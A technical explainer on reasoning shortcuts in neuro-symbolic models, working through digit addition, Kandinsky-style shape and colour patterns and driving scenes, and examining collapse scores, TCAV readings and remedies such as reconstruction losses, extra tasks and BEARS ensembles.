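Suppose one network reads each image on its own. It then gives a true digit the same learned digit wherever it appears, and every training pair becomes an equation. Let a be the learned digit for 6. The pair 0 + 6 = 6 gives 0 the value 6 − a, and 4 + 6 = 10 gives 4 the value 10 − a. From 4 + 8 = 12 it follows that 8 becomes a + 2, and from 2 + 8 = 10 that 2 becomes 8 − a. All five values must lie between 0 and 9, so a can be anything from 1 to 6:

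| a | 0 becomes | 2 becomes | 4 becomes | 6 becomes | 8 becomes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 | all wrong, none merged |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 | merges 0 and 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 | merges 0 and 6, 2 and 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | merges 2 and 6, 4 and 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | merges 4 and 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | none (the intended solution) |

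The training pairs link the even digits in a chain, 0–6–4–8–2. Moving from one row to the next raises every second value along the chain by one and lowers the others by one, so all the sums stay the same. The odd digits form the chain 5–1–9–3–7, with the same sums in the same order, so the same six rows apply to them with 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3 as the column headings. For the odd digits, the first row is the intended one.

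The even and odd digits never meet in training, so any row for the even digits can go with any row for the odd ones. That makes 36 solutions:

| Learned digits in use | Cls | Solutions | Of these, with every digit wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

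One of the ten solutions with five digits keeps the odd digits correct and uses the first row for the even ones. Both 0 and 5 become 5, both 2 and 7 become 7, and so on, so each learned digit stands for two true ones. This solution has a collapse score of 0.5. If all digits are equally frequent, its concept F1 is 0.33, because the even digits score 0 and each odd digit has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5.

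The even digits are either all correct or all wrong, because moving away from the intended row changes all five values. The same holds for the odd digits. In 25 of the 36 solutions, both groups are wrong, so concept F1 is 0. One of these 25 uses all ten digits, exchanging the even digits with the odd ones without merging any.

One more training pair, 8 + 8 = 16, could remove much of this freedom. Then a + 2 would have to be 8, so a would be 6 and every even digit would be correct.

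### Extractors that see both images at once

An extractor that receives both images together can choose its two learned digits jointly, so the same image may get different digits depending on the image it is paired with. Each of the 16 ordered pairs can then be mapped to any pair with the same sum. Seven ordered pairs add up to 6, nine to 10 and seven to 12, which gives 63^8, or about 248 trillion, solutions.

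Such an extractor can output 3 + 3 for every sum of 6, 5 + 5 for every 10 and 6 + 6 for every 12. It uses three digits, which gives a collapse score of 0.7. Two digits would not be enough, because two digits x and y can form only the sums 2x, x + y and 2y, which are evenly spaced, and 6, 10 and 12 are not.

However, an extractor that reads the images separately can also get every sum right with only three digits. If both groups follow the row for a = 3, all ten digits become 3, 5 or 7. The maximum collapse score for a model with perfect sums is therefore 0.7 in either design, so we cannot tell from the score which design a model has.

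Whether the extractor processes the digits together or separately matters more when the training data are complete. Marconato and colleagues repeated their XOR experiment on addition with all 100 digit pairs, again with 30 models per system. When the extractor saw both images at once, 97 percent of the DeepProbLog models learned a shortcut, as did 83 percent of those trained with the Semantic Loss and all of the Logic Tensor Networks. When it processed each digit separately, no model did.

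In an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, all the training pairs add up to 2 or 3. A joint extractor can then always output 2 as the first digit, and output the second as 0 when the sum is 2 and as 1 when the sum is 3. This corresponds to the XOR solution with one constant bit.

### What trained models did

Researchers have published scores for this task in two rounds. The first, in 2023, predates the collapse score. All figures are averages over ten runs:

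| System | Year | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Cls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 2023 | 0.85 | 0.001 | – |
| Semantic Loss | 2023 | 0.99 | 0.002 | – |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 2023 | 0.98 | 0.003 | – |
| DeepProbLog | 2024 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 2024 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The 2023 models of Marconato and colleagues processed the digits separately, so the 36 solutions apply to them. The equations predict a concept F1 near zero for solutions in which the even and odd digits are both wrong. If training picked one of the 36 solutions at random each time, the probability of all 20 runs of the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks ending in such a solution would be (25/36)^20, or about 1 in 1,500. Training therefore seems to favour the wrong solutions on this task.

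*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* offers a partial explanation. A handwritten 4 looks much like a 9, so early in training a network can easily learn to read it as 9. The sums then force 6 to become 1, 0 to become 5, 8 to become 3 and 2 to become 7, which is the first row of the table. Marconato and colleagues often found this shortcut in their trained models. This explanation accounts for the errors on the even digits, but not those on the odd ones.

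In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues reported a collapse score of 0.61 for DeepProbLog, with a standard deviation of 0.08, which means that an average run used about four of the ten digits. They also printed a confusion matrix for DeepProbLog and described the model as using roughly half of the digits.

The six solutions with four digits fit these scores much better than the solution with correct odd digits, which would have a concept F1 of 0.33 rather than 0.06. All six have a collapse score of 0.6 and get every digit wrong. Concept F1 had a standard deviation of 0.08 across runs, so some runs must have got a few digits right.

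Logic Tensor Networks scored 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so practically every run used three digits. A model needs at least three digits to get all the sums right, but these models still got many wrong, with a label F1 of 0.66. They had merged their digits without solving the task, so they were not shortcuts in the strict sense.

The same system had reached a label F1 of 0.98 a year earlier. One difference is that in 2024 both systems were trained with an entropy term, which rewards using more digits. The term may explain part of the gap, since the label F1 of Logic Tensor Networks fell from 0.98 to 0.82 when Marconato and colleagues added such a term in 2023.

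The 2024 scores are compatible with both kinds of extractor, and it is unclear which kind produced them. Bortolotti and colleagues write that these models process each digit individually, but they specify a network that takes a single image containing both digits and has 20 outputs, ten for each digit.

A model can misread digits without merging them. In MNMath, another *rsbench* task, the input has eight digits and the model must decide whether two equations hold: whether the first two digits have the same sum as the next two, and whether the fifth and sixth have the same product as the last two. Bortolotti and colleagues chose it because a model could read every digit as a 4, which makes both equations true. That reading gives the right labels only when both equations really hold, and DeepProbLog did not adopt it. Over five runs, its collapse score was 0.01, so it used nearly all ten digits,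 but its concept accuracy was 0.11, about what guessing would achieve. Its label accuracy was 0.80.

### Losses that keep the digits apart

One countermeasure is to penalise merging directly during training, for example with the reconstruction term from the XOR experiments. For handwritten digits, the extractor outputs the learned digits along with style variables, which describe features such as slant. The second network, the decoder, redraws the image from both, and the penalty grows with the difference between the original and the copy.

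The penalty prevents merging only if the style variables carry no information about the digit. Otherwise the decoder could recover the digit from them, and merging would not raise the penalty. Marconato and colleagues prove that, if style and digit stay separate, the extractors with the lowest reconstruction penalty are exactly those that map different concept vectors to different learned ones. These extractors can still swap concepts, as with XOR.

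For MNIST-EvenOdd, the effect depends on the decoder's input. If the decoder redraws each image from only the digit learned for that image, two solutions remain, the intended one and one that swaps even and odd digits. Both keep all ten digits distinct. If the decoder receives both learned digits together, two more solutions remain, each of which merges two digits. In one of them, 0 and 8 both become 4. The decoder can still distinguish them because 0 appears only next to 6, which becomes 2, so a 4 next to a 2 stands for a 0.

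In the experiment, reconstruction alone did not lead any of the three systems to the right digits, and concept F1 stayed at 0.1 percent or less. Label F1 fell from 85 to 80 percent for DeepProbLog and from 98 to 76 percent for Logic Tensor Networks, but stayed above 99 percent for the Semantic Loss. Concept F1 is 0 both when a model merges digits and gets every one wrong and when it swaps even and odd digits, so it is unclear from these results whether the models stopped merging. Combined with concept labels, reconstruction did help the Semantic Loss, raising concept F1 from 22 to 62 percent.

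Contrastive losses serve the same purpose without a decoder. They pull together the outputs for two versions of the same image (such as the original and a slightly rotated copy) and push apart the outputs for different images. A model that merges 4 and 9 gives the same output for images that the loss pushes apart, so its loss is higher. But a model that reads every 4 as a 9 and every 9 as a 4 gets the same loss as a correct model, because the loss compares outputs with each other and doesn't use digit names.

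The simplest contrastive losses have another weakness here, because they push apart any two different images, including two images of a 4. Avoiding this requires information about which images show the same digit, which the sums do not directly provide.

### New pairs and a second task

A model that misreads digits can go unnoticed until it is tested on pairs that were not in the training data. The solution with correct odd digits and the first row for the even ones raises 0, 2 and 4 by five and lowers 6 and 8 by five. Any sum of an even and an odd digit is therefore off by five. For example, 0 + 1 comes out as 5 + 1 = 6. A sum of two even digits is right only if one of them is too high and the other too low. Of the 67 ordered pairs outside the training data with at least one even digit, the model gets only four right (0 + 8 and 2 + 6, in either order), an accuracy of 6 percent.

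The experiments in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* come close to this figure. Continual learning means training on a series of tasks without keeping all the earlier data. The first task contained only the four even sums, and the second contained all pairs of odd digits. The second task determines the odd digits, since 1 + 1 = 2 fixes the 1, 3 + 3 = 6 fixes the 3, and so on. Marconato and colleagues then tested DeepProbLog on both tasks and on unseen pairs with one or two even digits.

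They compared several ways to preserve what the model had learned from the first task. Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores some earlier examples with the label scores that the old model gave them, and trains the new model to reproduce those scores. DER++ also stores the correct label. Their own method, COOL, stores the old model's probabilities for each digit as well and penalises the new model for departing from them. The following accuracies, in percent, are for runs in which 10 percent of the training examples had concept labels:

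| Method | Sums in both tasks | Digits in both tasks | Sums of unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| no replay | 59.9 | 49.4 | 12.3 |
| DER | 77.5 | 49.5 | 6.8 |
| DER++ | 82.1 | 49.4 | 5.0 |
| COOL | 70.7 | 80.2 | 57.1 |

With DER and DER++, the model identified about half the digits correctly, as expected if it got the odd digits right and all the even ones wrong. Its accuracy on unseen pairs was 5 to 7 percent, close to the 6 percent calculated above.

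The concept labels did not protect these models from the shortcut. The models could learn the correct even digits from the labels during the first task, but once training moved on to the odd digits, only the replayed sums constrained the even ones. Those sums are the four equations from the beginning, and the shortcut satisfies them as well as the correct digits do.

With concept labels for only 1 percent of the examples, or about 30 per task, COOL still reached 53 percent accuracy on unseen pairs. Without any concept labels, it reached only 5 percent, because it preserved digit predictions that were wrong from the start. COOL's accuracy on the two training tasks was lower than DER++'s, so comparing the methods only on sums like those in the training data would have favored DER++, even though it recognized digits less accurately.

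A second series of tasks in the same study shows that replaying sums can be enough if the sums determine the digits. The nine tasks cover the sums 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 16 and 17, with all the digit pairs that produce them. Every task includes a pair of equal digits, which determines one digit, and the other pairs then determine the rest. In the task with sums of 10 and 11, for example, 5 + 5 = 10 determines the 5, 5 + 6 = 11 the 6, and 4 + 6 = 10 the 4. Trained on all nine tasks at once, DeepProbLog got about 99 percent of the digits right without any concept labels. Trained on one task after another, it still got 81 percent right with DER and 85 percent with COOL.

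A new task can also bring a new rule. If a model that has learned to read 4 as 9 and 6 as 1 has to multiply, it will compute 4 × 6 as 9 × 1 = 9, although its sum for the same pair is correct. The same disagreement is useful if the model has to predict both results during training. Marconato and colleagues tested this on a small dataset, MNIST-AddMul, with only three pairs of digits. The table gives concept F1 in percent:

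| Label in training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| product | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| sum and product | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

When trained on the product alone, the models using the Semantic Loss and the Logic Tensor Networks never recognised one of the digits, even though their label F1 was at least 98 percent. When trained on both labels, all three systems learned nearly every digit correctly.

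Products would also determine the digits in MNIST-EvenOdd if the model reads the images separately. Since 0 × 6 = 0, the learned values 6 − a and a must multiply to 0, and of the six possible values of a, only a = 6 works. For the odd digits, 1 × 9 = 9 leaves only the intended row. This approach requires finding a second task that uses the same concepts and collecting labels for it, which Marconato and colleagues acknowledge may be impractical in some applications.

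## Shapes and colours: a collapse score of zero with wrong concepts

The objects in Kand-Logic, a task in *rsbench* inspired by the paintings of Wassily Kandinsky, have two properties to recognise, shape and colour, whereas a digit has only one. Each input consists of three images with three objects each, and every object is a square, circle or triangle in red, blue or yellow. The model must predict whether the three images fit a common pattern.

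The colours within an image can be all the same, two alike and one different, or all different, and so can the shapes. The correct answer is "yes" if all three images fall into the same category for colour or for shape. The rule only compares objects within an image, so the answer doesn't depend on which particular colours or shapes appear.

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) introduced the version with 4,000 training examples that later experiments use. The answer is "yes" in half the examples. In the other half, the first two images share a pattern that the third breaks. Models that processed a whole image at once were not accurate enough, so the researchers cut out the objects and gave them to the network one at a time.

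### Trading shape for colour

Because the rule treats all colours alike, a model can rename them in any of 6 ways without changing an answer. It can do the same with the shapes, which makes 36 combinations. Marconato and colleagues point out that the rule also treats colour and shape alike, so a model can report an object's colour as its shape and its shape as its colour, which doubles the number to 72. One of these is the intended solution, and the other 71 are shortcuts that give the right answer for every possible input, so more training data cannot rule them out.

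In one of the 71, red objects become squares, blue ones circles and yellow ones triangles, while squares become red, circles blue and triangles yellow:

| Image | True objects | Learned objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red square, red circle, blue triangle | red square, blue square, yellow circle |
| 2 | yellow circle, blue circle, yellow circle | blue triangle, blue circle, blue triangle |
| 3 | blue square, red square, red triangle | red circle, red square, yellow square |

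The true answer is "yes", because each image has two objects of one colour and a third of another. In the learned version the colours no longer match, but each image now has two objects of one shape and a third of another, so the answer is still "yes".

The model describes only red squares, blue circles and yellow triangles correctly, and gets the other six combinations of colour and shape wrong. If all nine are equally frequent and an evaluator scores colours and shapes separately, concept F1 is 0.33, the same as for guessing. The collapse score is 0 because the model outputs all nine combinations.

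Marconato and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in a trained model with perfect label accuracy. The model classified every red object as a square, every blue one as a circle and every yellow one as a triangle.

### Why merging costs accuracy here

In the XOR task, a model could merge concepts without getting any label wrong. In Kand-Logic this is impossible if the network reads each object separately and must be right on every possible input. Suppose it reads blue squares as red squares, and consider two inputs that share the same third image:

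| | First and second image | Third image | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | three red squares | red square, red circle, red triangle | yes |
| Input B | two red squares, one blue square | red square, red circle, red triangle | no |

In input A, every image has a single colour. In input B, the first two images have two colours and the third has one, and the shapes don't match either. The merged model describes both inputs identically, so it gets one of them wrong. The same construction works for any other pair of objects a model might merge. If the merged objects differ only in shape, the third image must show one shape in three colours instead of one colour in three shapes.

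A merged model can still get most labels right. Suppose it derives both the learned colour and the learned shape from the true colour alone. It then uses only three of the nine combinations, which gives a collapse score of 0.67, and fails only when the images share a shape pattern but no colour pattern. If the objects were drawn at random, the model would label 79 percent of inputs correctly.

### What trained models did

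Bortolotti and colleagues trained several kinds of model on Kand-Logic, with ten runs each. The table gives averages and standard deviations for four kinds that received no concept labels during training:

| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Cls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.87 ± 0.15 | 0.25 ± 0.09 | 0.69 ± 0.04 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 0.00 ± 0.01 |
| plain network | 0.72 ± 0.08 | 0.33 ± 0.01 | 0.17 ± 0.01 |
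| CLIP | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.32 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.01 |

The collapse score treats each object's colour and shape as one combined value, which gives nine columns. DeepProbLog's score of 0.69 therefore means it used about three of the nine combinations. Eight runs with three combinations and two runs with two would produce exactly this average and standard deviation.

Logic Tensor Networks used all nine concept values, but their concept F1 was close to chance. A model can thus use every concept value and still apply most of them incorrectly.

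The scores don't show which wrong concepts the models learned. If each run had picked one of the 72 solutions at random, concept F1 would average 0.33 but vary much more between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. Solutions that swap shape and colour always score 0.33, which is closer to the observed 0.35 ± 0.04. But any of the 72 would give perfect labels, and the models' label F1 was only 0.77, so at least some runs had not found a complete solution.

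Merging may partly explain DeepProbLog's lower concept F1. A model that calls every object red gets about a third of the colours right, but its macro F1 for colour is only 0.17, because blue and yellow each score 0.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to which concepts are wrong. Marconato and colleagues gave DeepProbLog concept labels for ten red squares, then repeatedly added labels for the objects it was least certain about. This worked no better than choosing objects at random, and concept accuracy levelled off at around 75 percent.

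They then trained an ensemble of extractors one after another, rewarding each for predicting the answers correctly and for disagreeing with the earlier ones about the concepts. Where several interpretations fit the labels, the extractors disagree and their average becomes uncertain. Choosing objects by this uncertainty raised concept accuracy above 90 percent with 50 requests. Label accuracy was high in every case, so it did not reveal the difference in concept accuracy.

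### Two systems with the same rules

DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks received the same rules and cut-out objects and had the same extractor architecture, but one used about a third of the concept combinations and the other used all of them.

One possible cause is the entropy term, which can lower the collapse score without improving the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues list an entropy weight of 0.8 for Logic Tensor Networks on Kand-Logic, but list no entropy term for DeepProbLog. A concept F1 near chance would fit this explanation.

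The term is probably not the full explanation, because both systems had it on digit addition and Logic Tensor Networks still used only three digits. On Kand-Logic, the two systems also differed in how they turn rules into a training signal, in the learning rate (ten times higher for Logic Tensor Networks) and in the number of examples per training step.

Bortolotti and colleagues mention the score of zero as an exception but do not explain it. They report no comparison on this task that changes only one of these settings, so the cause is still unknown. In their 2026 survey, Marconato and colleagues stress that changing the neuro-symbolic architecture is not enough to avoid shortcuts. The two systems are consistent with this, since their concepts are poor whether or not they merge them.

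### Reading concepts out of networks that have none

The other two models in the table have no concept layer. The plain network is an ordinary classifier trained to predict answers from images. CLIP is an existing network that was trained to match images with captions. Bortolotti and colleagues stored its numerical descriptions of the images and trained a small network on them. Both models received the whole input instead of cut-out objects.

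Reasoning shortcuts are not well defined for such models, because they contain no explicit rules. But a network may still learn concepts implicitly. To look for them, the researchers used TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which works in four steps:

1. Collect inputs with and without a concept, such as "red".
2. Run them through the trained network and record the activations, the numbers that one of its layers computes.
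3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. Its weights form a vector v, which points from "not red" towards "red".
4. For a new input, compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to the activations, and count the concept as present if gradient · v is positive.

The gradient measures how the output would change if the activations changed slightly. A positive gradient for "red" therefore means that a slight increase in the "red" activation would raise the output. It doesn't show whether the object is red.

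A driving example makes the difference clear. Suppose a network represents pedestrians and red lights perfectly, and computes its score for "stop" as

2 × pedestrian + 3 × red light

Increasing "pedestrian" raises this score in every image, even one of an empty road. TCAV would therefore report both concepts as present in all images, and the network would seem to have merged all its concepts, so the method overestimates collapse here.

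In Kand-Logic, making an object redder supports the answer "yes" if the change completes a common pattern and weakens it if the change breaks one. The direction of this effect depends on the other objects, so it can vary between inputs even when the object's true colour doesn't. This variation can fill columns that would otherwise be empty, which lowers the collapse score.

Bortolotti and colleagues contradict themselves about whether TCAV makes the measured collapse too low or too high. In the main text, they attribute the low collapse of the plain network and CLIP partly to noise from TCAV. In the appendix, they write that TCAV can lead to overestimating collapse, and cite the main text as if it said the same. They explain that the concepts may not be separable by a linear classifier, so TCAV can misread them even when the classifier does well on new examples. Both errors are possible,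 and the published scores don't show which has the larger effect.

CLIP reaches a label F1 of 0.99, which requires information about which objects match in colour or shape, but its concept F1 is 0.32. TCAV may have failed to find the concepts, or the network may never have represented "red" as such, since the rule only requires knowing whether colours are equal. The concept score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

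The plain network's collapse score of 0.17 is also doubtful. With nine columns, a single run can score 0.11 or 0.22 but nothing in between, so an average of 0.17 would have a standard deviation of at least 0.05, not the reported 0.01. A separate table in the appendix gives 0.00 for all seven of the network's layers. Bortolotti and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

### The same networks on digits

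On MNIST-EvenOdd, the addition task with 16 training pairs, the two networks had these scores:

| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Cls |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain network | 0.57 ± 0.38 | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.29 ± 0.34 |
| CLIP | 0.62 ± 0.14 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.48 ± 0.17 |

If the collapse scores are taken at face value, the plain network used about seven digits, CLIP about five and DeepProbLog about four. Bortolotti and colleagues' confusion matrix for the plain network also shows most digits in use. They call this dense activation, and note that a low collapse score can be a sign of it. In that case, the learned digits are spread over many columns of the matrix but don't correspond to the true digits.

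That matrix may not be typical of the ten runs. A standard deviation of 0.34 around an average of 0.29 means the runs differed widely. For instance, seven runs at 0.1 and three at 0.8 would give nearly the same figures. Label F1 varied just as much, so some runs probably failed to learn the task.

The collapse score also depends on which layer TCAV reads:

| Layer of the plain network | Concept accuracy | Cls |
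|---|---|---|
| first convolutional layer | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| second convolutional layer | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| first fully connected layer | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| second fully connected layer | 0.11 | 0.29 |

Convolutional layers detect local features such as strokes, and the fully connected layers after them combine these features into an answer. At every layer, concept accuracy is close to the 0.10 expected from guessing, so the readings give no evidence that TCAV found the digits. The last column is therefore not evidence that the network merges digits on the way to the output.

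On MNMath, the task with two equations, the same method gave the plain network a collapse score of 0.80, which means it used about two digits, while DeepProbLog scored 0.01. On MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog had the higher score. Concept accuracy on MNMath was again about 0.10 for both systems. Bortolotti and colleagues plan to replace TCAV with more advanced tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks.

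## Driving scenes: pedestrians merged with red lights

The example of pedestrians and red lights is a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images chosen to show busy scenes in which several actions are possible. Each image is annotated by hand with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four actions: drive forward, stop, turn left and turn right. The training set has 16,082 images.

Six of the 21 concepts are reasons to stop: a red light, a stop sign, a car, a pedestrian, a rider or some other obstacle. Three are reasons to drive forward, and the other twelve concern turns. Bortolotti and colleagues give the rule for stopping as

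red light or stop sign or obstacle → stop

where "obstacle" stands for the last four of the six.

### Why the rules don't separate them

In the full dataset, the ambiguity between pedestrians and red lights extends to all six reasons to stop. At least one reason is present in 2^6 − 1 = 63 combinations, and a model can predict "red light" for all 63 while still predicting "stop" correctly every time.

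The other traffic rules don't always prevent the extractor from confusing pedestrians with red lights. For example, one rule is that a light can't be red and green at once. If the extractor reads a pedestrian as a red light when the real light is green, it can still satisfy this rule by leaving out the green light, and the action is still "stop".

In *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Song and Hoehndorf (2026) condense the 21 concepts into six: red light, green light, pedestrian, rider, vehicle ahead and clear path. In their version, the car may go when a green light or a clear path is present and the other four concepts are absent. Of the 64 possible combinations, 3 yield "go" and 61 yield "stop". A model could get every label right using only two of these combinations, one for each action.

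### A rule that would separate them

To separate the two concepts, a rule has to treat them differently. Marconato and colleagues give one in their 2026 survey: in an emergency, the car may proceed if there is no pedestrian on the street. Suppose a model has to predict the correct action for each image twice, once under the usual rule and once for an emergency:

| True scene | Usual rule | Emergency rule |
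|---|---|---|
| neither | go | go |
| red light only | stop | go |
| pedestrian only | stop | stop |
| pedestrian and red light | stop | stop |

The usual rule alone allows the 27 remappings counted earlier for the three "stop" scenes. With both labels, only the last two rows are still interchangeable, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 remappings. In all four, the model recognises every pedestrian and can only be wrong about whether there is also a red light.

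The second label is hard to get because ordinary driving data don't record what an ambulance should have done in the same scene. An engineer could compute that label from concept annotations, but could just as well train the extractor on those annotations directly.

An expert could instead add constraints on the concepts themselves, which requires no new labels. Marconato and colleagues call this the most direct remedy, but warn that experts may not be available and that a constraint may exclude the correct concepts along with the wrong ones. For example, a rule that pedestrians and red lights never occur together would forbid the correct description of any scene that contains both, and a model that reports every pedestrian as a red light would still satisfy it.

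### Scores on synthetic scenes

BDD-OIA is a fixed collection of images, so it may lack the scenes needed to test a new rule. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore built SDD-OIA, which has the same concepts, actions and default rules but uses computer-generated 3D street scenes. Their program picks the actions, then concepts that lead to them, then objects that show these concepts, and then renders the image. It places every object where the car's camera can see it, so the image always determines the concepts.

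They trained each kind of model ten times on 6,820 images. The four kinds below received no concept labels:

| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Cls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 0.86 ± 0.04 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 0.46 ± 0.04 | 0.81 ± 0.02 |
| plain network | 0.93 ± 0.18 | 0.44 ± 0.02 | 0.43 ± 0.28 |
| CLIP | 0.90 ± 0.09 | 0.43 ± 0.04 | 0.23 ± 0.02 |

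The F1 scores are averages over the four actions and the 21 concepts. In their appendix, Bortolotti and colleagues describe the last column as the single score for whole vectors explained earlier, although their label for it, "mCls", suggests an average.

The numbers are consistent with the appendix. A single yes-or-no concept can't score above 0.5, so an average over 21 of them couldn't reach 0.86. An average over the four groups of concepts (for driving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right), which *rsbench* can also compute, could reach 0.86, but it can't exceed 0.96, and an appendix table for the same task contains a score of 0.99. Another appendix table repeats the plain network's 0.43 under the heading "Cls", without the "m".

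The two neuro-symbolic systems' scores are high enough to prove merging. DeepProbLog's Cls of 0.86 means that the vectors it predicted make up 14 percent of all true or predicted vectors. At least 86 percent were therefore true vectors that it never predicted. For every different vector it predicted, the test images contained between 0.86/0.14 = 6.1 and 1/0.14 = 7.1 different true ones. For Logic Tensor Networks, the ratio is between 4.3 and 5.3.

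This argument fails for the plain network and CLIP, because a score below 0.5 is possible without merging. Their concepts also come from TCAV, whose readings are unreliable. At the layer that gave the plain network its 0.43, the average concept accuracy was 0.49, no better than chance. Random readings produce many different vectors, which keeps the score low. The 0.99 mentioned above is for the same layer but comes from a second analysis, which Bortolotti and colleagues describe only as "with synthetic images".

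These totals cover all 21 concepts, so they don't show how often a model confused pedestrians with red lights. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks also got a considerable share of the actions wrong. Some of their concept errors may therefore be ordinary mistakes, not shortcuts that lead to the right action.

### When an ambulance may cross red lights

Bortolotti and colleagues then tested the trained models on 1,000 further scenes with changed rules. The vehicle is now an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, and the rules for turning change in a similar way. (As printed, the formula applies both the old and the new rule when there is no emergency, which is presumably a misprint.) Label F1 fell for every model:

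| Model | Cls | Label F1 with the new rules | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.86 | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.81 | 0.72 ± 0.06 | 0.10 |
| plain network | 0.43 | 0.47 ± 0.19 | 0.46 |
| CLIP | 0.23 | 0.81 ± 0.06 | 0.09 |

The drop does not follow the collapse score. The plain network had the largest drop with a middling score, while Logic Tensor Networks and CLIP had similar drops despite very different scores. Adding the bottleneck model from the same experiment, which had some concept labels (Cls 0.68, drop 0.15), gives a correlation of −0.2 over five models, which are too few to establish a correlation in either direction.

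The test also means something different for the two purely neural models. An engineer can replace DeepProbLog's old rules with the new ones and keep the extractor, but the plain network and CLIP contain no rules to replace. Bortolotti and colleagues don't explain how they indicate the emergency to these two models. If they don't indicate it, the models' drop mostly measures how often the old and new rules disagree, regardless of which concepts the models learned.

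Even among neuro-symbolic models, the drop does not necessarily follow Cls, because it depends on which concepts a model merges and which name it gives them. For example, suppose a clear road, a red light and a pedestrian are equally frequent scenes in an emergency. The correct action is to stop for the pedestrian and go in the other two scenes.

| What the extractor does | Cls | Actions in an emergency | Share correct |
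|---|---|---|---|
| gets everything right | 0 | go, go, stop | 1 |
| reports a pedestrian as a red light | 0.33 | go, go, go | 0.67 |
| reports a red light as a pedestrian | 0.33 | go, stop, stop | 0.67 |
| swaps the two | 0 | go, stop, go | 0.33 |

The two merged models have the same collapse score and accuracy, but one drives into pedestrians and the other only waits at red lights. The swapped model is the worst of the four, even though its collapse score is zero. A model that merged cars with riders would do no worse under the new rule, since the ambulance has to stop for both.

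### Why the wrong concept comes with high confidence

A concept extractor could give a warning when it is uncertain whether an image shows a pedestrian or a red light, but most neuro-symbolic predictors can't express this uncertainty because they treat the concepts as independent. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a model can represent uncertainty between competing interpretations only in extremely rare cases.

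The driving rule shows why. Suppose the model gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each. As in the two-bit XOR task, some of the probability then goes to a combination with the wrong label. Here, the combination with neither concept gets 0.25, so "stop" gets only 0.75, and the training loss penalises the shortfall. The probability of "stop" reaches 1 only if one of the two concepts has probability 1, so training pushes the model to be certain of at least one. If it has merged pedestrians into "red light", it will be certain that there is a red light when there is only a pedestrian.

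Van Krieken and colleagues trained an independent model 20 times on the XOR of two digit images, using one network for both digits. All 20 runs learned to predict the label, but 11 confidently classified every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, about the number expected if the correct and swapped readings were equally likely.

They then trained a network with one output for each of the four digit pairs, which can represent any distribution over the pairs. When the two digits differed, it gave a probability of 0.5 to each of the two pairs that fit the label. This required a special loss that favours an equal split between all combinations that fit the label. With the usual loss, such flexible models also tend towards certainty.

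An equal split doesn't overstate what the label reveals, but it is not very informative because it depends only on the label. If a driving model learned it perfectly, every "stop" scene would get a probability of 1/3 for each of "pedestrian only", "red light only" and "both". The probability of a pedestrian would then be 2/3 at every red light, even on an empty road. An ambulance that stopped whenever a pedestrian was likely would therefore stop at every red light, even though it is allowed to cross.

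Independence is popular because it keeps the computation manageable. For 21 concepts, an independent model needs 21 probabilities per image, while a full distribution over all combinations needs about two million. Researchers disagree about how much harm the assumption does. Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) argue that earlier criticism rested on atypical settings, and that a language such as DeepProbLog can represent any distribution. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that this requires adding random variables to the program, which benchmark experiments usually don't do. They also point out that the problem used to defend the assumption contained no reasoning shortcuts.

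### Ensembles and diffusion models

BEARS, the ensemble method tested earlier on coloured shapes, gets around the restriction because averaging models that each treat concepts as independent can produce a distribution in which the concepts are dependent. If one extractor assigns probability 1 to a red light and 0 to a pedestrian, and another does the reverse, their average gives each concept a probability of 0.5 but still predicts "stop" with probability 1. The uncertainty about each concept serves as a warning, and obtaining it requires no concept annotations.

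If all the extractors read pedestrians as red lights despite the reward for disagreeing, their average is as confident as a single model.

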